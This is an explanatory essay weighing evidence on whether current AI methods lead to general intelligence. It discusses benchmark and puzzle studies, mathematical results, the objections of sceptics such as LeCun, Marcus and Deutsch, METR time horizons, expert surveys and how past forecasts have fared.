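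Unlike Astra, the spring models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept treating unfamiliar games as ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on controls that would have made sense in those games. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, carried that idea into the second level and never recovered. A sceptic would expect such mistakes from a system that retrieves the nearest match from its training. They are good evidence for the sceptic's view of those two models, but Astra's play is equally good evidence that the failing wasn't permanent.

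ARC Prize has a stake in how people interpret its scores, and five AI laboratories sponsor it, though an academic panel audits its testing. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, and it points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-life situations.

### Kiwis, towers and rhymes

Several well-known experiments changed an easy problem slightly to see whether models could still solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one version to the next. Adding a remark that made no difference to the answer had a larger effect, reducing accuracy by up to 65 per cent across the models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday,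 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

Ivanova and colleagues later objected that many of the drops from new names and numbers were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new numbers were often larger, which makes the sums harder. The kiwi result is more robust, but children make the same kind of mistake. Around 1980, French researchers asked pupils how old a ship's captain was if he had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and most added the animals. Those children could understand addition, but they had also learned that the numbers in a school problem are there to be used. A model trained on thousands of school problems could easily have learned the same thing.

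In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 and 10 discs need 1,023. The models solved small towers but failed completely on larger ones, although the same method works for any number of discs. They failed even when the researchers gave them the method.

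Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of these failures came from the test. For 15 discs, the list of 32,767 moves was too long for the models' output limit. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution at the larger sizes, so the scoring penalised models for not finding one. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models could write it.

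He was clearly right about the river puzzle, and partly right about the tower puzzle. A thousand moves would take perhaps 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the models were allowed, so the limit doesn't explain the failures at 10 discs, but simple slips might. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves correctly about 36 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). At 99 per cent per move, it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. Someone who knew the method but had to recite the moves without touching the discs would probably fail too. The result shows that those models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure, which is a real weakness, but not the same as failing to understand the procedure.

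Of the three papers, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, gives the most reason to doubt that models are competent. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The team asked models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models' definitions were correct about 94 per cent of the time, but their use of the concepts was less reliable. GPT-4o, for example, correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme as one in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly identified the word as not rhyming. When models sorted examples of concepts they had just defined, their error rate was still 55 per cent of the rate expected from guessing.

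Exams for people need only a few questions because someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for machines, so their exam results can't be interpreted in the same way. The argument is convincing, and it fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers by one process and explained addition by another. But the gap between defining a concept and using it can be partial. The models used the concepts correctly more often than chance, which they would not have done if they had no understanding of them at all.

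All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of GPT-6 Astra. The broader claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down on long problems now looks doubtful as a general rule. In one of its games, Astra was still tracking its position, its load and the direction it was facing after more than 700 frames. The point about exams applies to any model.

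### New mathematics

A mathematical problem that nobody has solved is a better test of novelty than a puzzle with hidden answers, because the model cannot have seen the solution. FrontierMath comes close to this standard. It is a set of difficult, unpublished problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. Problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. A computer can check the answers, so the marking is objective. But OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so outsiders have to trust that it didn't train on them. In June 2026, Epoch AI also released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42 per cent of the whole set.

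OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has settled the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of roads where closing a single road never cuts one place off from another, one can choose a set of round trips so that every road belongs to exactly two of them. If the proof is right, the model didn't copy it, since no proof existed before.

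In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without such a proof could contain errors, and they remain claims until mathematicians have checked them.

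What these results show about the models depends partly on how many attempts failed. If a company ran a model on 10,000 open problems and published the 100 proofs that passed the checker, the proofs would be genuine, but the model's success rate would be 1 per cent. A mathematician with that success rate would have a poor reputation, but she would still have proved some results.

### Retrieval, search or problem-solving

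Someone who thinks that language models only reproduce outputs can explain all this in two ways. A model may retrieve something similar from its training and adapt it, or it may make a huge number of attempts while a checker throws away the bad ones.

A system that settles an open conjecture cannot have retrieved the whole answer, and one that solves a hidden game is very unlikely to have done so. It is much harder to rule out that the system retrieved its methods. But if "retrieval" includes choosing the right technique, adapting it and noticing where it fails, then retrieval is not evidence that the system lacks understanding.

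Search can solve more unfamiliar problems than one might expect. In 2020 the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden grids by trying combinations of handmade operations until one fitted the examples, though few people would call that program intelligent. In mathematics, search fails without guidance because there are too many possibilities. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, so anything that finds one has to be good at ignoring nearly all the others. In ARC-AGI-3, every attempt in the game uses a move. A model can search in its private reasoning without using moves, but only after it has worked out the rules well enough to predict what its moves would do. Search can therefore explain how Astra planned its route through a maze, but not how it learned in a few moves what the controls did.

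Some present systems solve problems that were new to them, and the simplest explanation is that they have a general ability to solve problems. How general that ability is remains uncertain, because nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with a definite goal and a reliable way to check success. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where training could reward exactly correct answers. Mathematics and programming fit this description, as do games that show a screen when the player wins.

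Most scientific research can't be checked automatically, since no program can determine whether a result is interesting or an experiment was the right one to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, the judges already had their own answers in mind, and Opus 4.8 was well behind Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But the outcome was much the same when GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI credits with settling a conjecture from the 1970s, was tested on one of the two papers.

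## Whether present methods lead to general intelligence

A machine could solve many unfamiliar problems without leading to one that can do everything people can. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, compared its successes with climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets higher with every branch, but no tree is tall enough, and climbing doesn't teach anyone to build a rocket. Kassan takes the same view of chatbots, writing in Skeptic that ChatGPT is not a step towards general intelligence, just as the chess program Stockfish cannot play noughts and crosses.

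In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble asks whether language models are only a "commercially viable local maximum". In mathematics, a local maximum is like the top of a small hill. Someone who walks only uphill in fog will stop there, even if there is a mountain across the valley.

Dreyfus compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Early gains alone can't show whether the comparison applies, because they could occur whether or not present methods lead to general intelligence. It would apply if progress stopped while spending and computing power kept growing, or if general intelligence needed some ability that hadn't improved at all while test scores rose. Sceptics disagree about which ability that might be.

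### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks general intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, which a system trained to predict sequences of tokens doesn't have. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that "AI sucks", and that its command of language fools people into thinking it is smart. He said language models are useful and have a market, but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to train networks on video and other sensory data instead, and to have them predict the gist of what happens next rather than every detail.

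IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes his comparison between a language model and a four-year-old, who he says has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest model has from text. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, in four years. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second, the total is about 10¹⁴ bytes. If a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, its training text comes to about 9 × 10¹³ bytes.

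Counting bytes overstates how informative vision is, because one moment looks much like the next, while people usually write to tell others something new. LeCun says blind children get their data through touch, but the totals would match only if touch carried about as much data as vision. His conclusion that nobody will reach human-level intelligence "by just training on text" could be true without affecting the leading laboratories, which use much more than text.

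The network trained only on lists of Othello moves kept track of the board, so token prediction can produce at least a small world model. LeCun can answer that a board is already divided into separate squares, while something like spilt milk has no such ready-made parts. If a robot whose controller still worked by predicting tokens learned to clean up an unfamiliar kitchen after a few hours' practice, that would be strong evidence against his view.

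Gary Marcus, a psychologist who co-signed one of the critical letters in Nature, has long objected that neural networks are unreliable. He thinks they need symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules that apply to every case of a kind, as the rule for carrying applies to every sum. The narrow rules of thumb that researchers found in models doing arithmetic are an example of what he objects to. His objection would be hard to sustain if models made no more mistakes in ordinary office work than a careful professional does, without any symbolic help that the professional lacks.

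*Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, lists claims from a talk Deutsch gave to a Cambridge audience, including "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." He said that general intelligence was inevitable but very hard to achieve, and that there was no sign it was imminent. He also said that an AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of a general intelligence. The idea seems to be that a good chess program does what its designers specified, while a person may decide that chess is pointless and invent something better.

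By this standard, even hundreds of new proofs might not count, because people posed the problems and success meant passing a checker. Deutsch would find it harder to explain a system built by present methods that noticed a problem nobody had posed and gave an explanation that specialists adopted.

Other researchers think that present systems lack lasting learning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the findings of a panel of 24 experts convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel says that these systems plan poorly over long periods, lack people's structured memory of particular events and can't learn continuously.

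Developers normally stop changing a model's weights when they release it. If a customer mentions that she hates phone calls, the model can use that fact for the rest of the conversation, but it can do so the following week only if the surrounding software adds a note to its input. Such notes work well for facts but poorly for skills like surgery, which people can't learn from reading alone. Developers could keep training a model while it is in use, but new training tends to damage what a network has already learned.

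Better notes have already helped a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with its full memory than without it, though only over a few hours of a video game. The stronger claim, that lasting learning requires a new method, would look wrong if an AI that carried over only notes from day to day improved as much in a year on the job as a new graduate.

Someone can hold any of these views and still expect general intelligence fairly soon. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the writer Newport compares people who plan for superintelligent machines to scientists who design fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone knows how to clone one. A reader, Steven, who researches AI safety, replied that he too doubts that language models lead to superintelligence. But he argued that brains work by some algorithm, and that 20 years is long enough for researchers to find and develop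 several new approaches. He guessed that the chance of superintelligence within that time was about 50 per cent.

### Longer tasks and automated research

People who think present methods will succeed point out that models keep getting better at nearly everything that anyone measures. They rely especially on the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

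P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which means the model should complete about four in five tasks that take a skilled person that long. Three weeks earlier, the best figure on METR's chart was 1.5 hours.

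*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) cites METR's 2025 finding that horizons double every seven months, and growth since 2024 has been faster. But horizons are nearing the limit of what METR can measure reliably, because it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. An 80 per cent success rate is also low for real work. A project that needed ten such jobs to go right would succeed only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰) unless somebody caught the mistakes. METR's tasks, like the mathematics and the games, also mostly have a definite right answer.

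METR is independent of the companies whose models it tests. The companies also publish figures for the share of their code and research that AI produces, but each company uses its own employees and models to do the counting, and it sells the product being measured. Outsiders also can't check what counts as a piece of research.

AI plays a growing role in AI research, and if present models become good enough researchers, they might find the ingredients that sceptics say are missing. Present methods would then lead to general intelligence even though they lack some of what it needs. Newport calls the idea that each AI will build a smarter one a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because it lets people avoid explaining how the first step would work.

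*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* offers some evidence about the first step. It describes The AI Scientist, a system that runs computer experiments and writes papers about them. With the organisers' permission, its developers submitted three papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference, planning to withdraw them whatever the outcome. Reviewers accepted one, which the developers call a milestone. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main conference. If each paper had an average chance, at least one of the three would be accepted 97 per cent of the time.

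In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents running on stronger models did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected their results. If experts keep rejecting such work while time horizons grow from hours to weeks, that would weaken the optimists' case by suggesting that horizons measure something other than the ability to do research. A horizon that stayed flat for two or three years, despite much more computing power and longer test tasks, would be stronger evidence against their view.

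### What counts as a present method

The dispute is hard to settle because the methods keep changing. A leading system in 2026 combines next-token training with reinforcement learning, private reasoning that searches through possible solutions, software tools and some form of memory. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls betting in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: more pretraining, more reinforcement learning, more computation while answering and better software around the model.

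A sceptic might have said in 2022 that next-token prediction would never produce a reliable reasoner. Laboratories then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and models became much better at reasoning. The sceptic can say she was right that developers would have to add something. Her opponents can reply that developers kept the same kind of network and the same first stage of training, and that the addition took a couple of years.

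Marcus could make a similar claim whenever a language model writes a program and runs it. The software that runs the program follows explicit rules, so the combined system is partly symbolic. But the network determines what the program does, and nobody had to design a symbolic reasoner for it. If such systems succeed, that would support Marcus's view of what a reliable system contains, but it would also count against the view that building one takes a fundamentally different approach.

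LeCun's position could become just as hard to test. If a future model learned from text, video and a robot's movements, and then matched people at everything, he could say that it had acquired a world model from sensory data, while its developers could say that they had extended what they were doing in 2026. To prevent this, both sides would have to specify now which part of the methods is in dispute. For LeCun, that might be whether the model still learns by predicting tokens, and for those who stress lasting learning, whether its weights change while it is in use. "Present methods" would then mean the parts that laboratories already combine, with more data, computing power and practice. If general intelligence arrived that way, the sceptics would be wrong about the methods, even if they still had objections to the finished machine.

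### What researchers expect

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67 per cent of respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. About 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The question covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline presents the result as being about language models. It was also limited to scaling, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect a modest improvement in methods to succeed. The Decoder also reports that 60 per cent of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need at least half of its methods to be symbolic. It is unclear how to measure that share in a network that writes programs.

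A smaller, newer poll covered methods more directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52.4 per cent said general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent said current methods are enough, and 26.2 per cent said they might be. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

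In the same poll, 23 people (22.3 per cent) thought general intelligence already existed, defined as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in training. That is three more than the 20 who said that current methods are enough. But if general intelligence already exists, current methods must be enough, so at least three respondents contradicted themselves or were less sure than their first answer suggested.

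The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, about dates rather than methods. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system on sale to the public must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If it did happen, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the expert medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

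This question asks people to predict what a panel will think, which isn't quite the same as asking what is true. The wording matters in practice. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, needed a correction after a critic found an error involving a question framed this way.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. Its latest results appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, got replies from about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of those replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

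Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. Progress is the obvious explanation for the earlier dates, though a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023, the year of the biggest drop.

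The survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their 50 per cent date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. Yet the two dates are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. A gap this large is a good reason to treat both dates as rough opinions.

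### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Todd compared recent forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. The table shows some that were too slow.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
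| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He adds that a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, turned out to be close, though Marcus had dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

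Todd thinks he went wrong partly by reading test scores as if they rose in a straight line. On the curve that scores tend to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be making a similar mistake about time horizons. They gave even odds that a model would have an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030. The chart showed 1.5 hours when their survey opened, and doubling every seven months from there would reach eight hours in September 2027. Their forecast therefore implies a slowdown, though they may have good reasons to expect one.

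None of this refutes Dreyfus, since methods can improve faster than expected without leading to general intelligence. The forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue, and revenue shows only that people find a product worth paying for. Todd argued in 2025 that general intelligence might arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in showing that sceptics underestimated the pace of progress.

The boldest predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the "loudest", five of which had come due by September. Only one of the five came true, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it would be writing 90 per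 cent of code by then. Predictions chosen for being loud are a poor sample of forecasts in general. Todd agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, but says they were only slightly so, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Specialists who follow the evidence closely have revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, co-authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for general intelligence later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their group moved its dates slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One milestone the group tries to date is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

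Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A machine that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could do nearly all desk work better than most professionals, so it should eventually affect both. This might take some years, because firms take time to change how they work.
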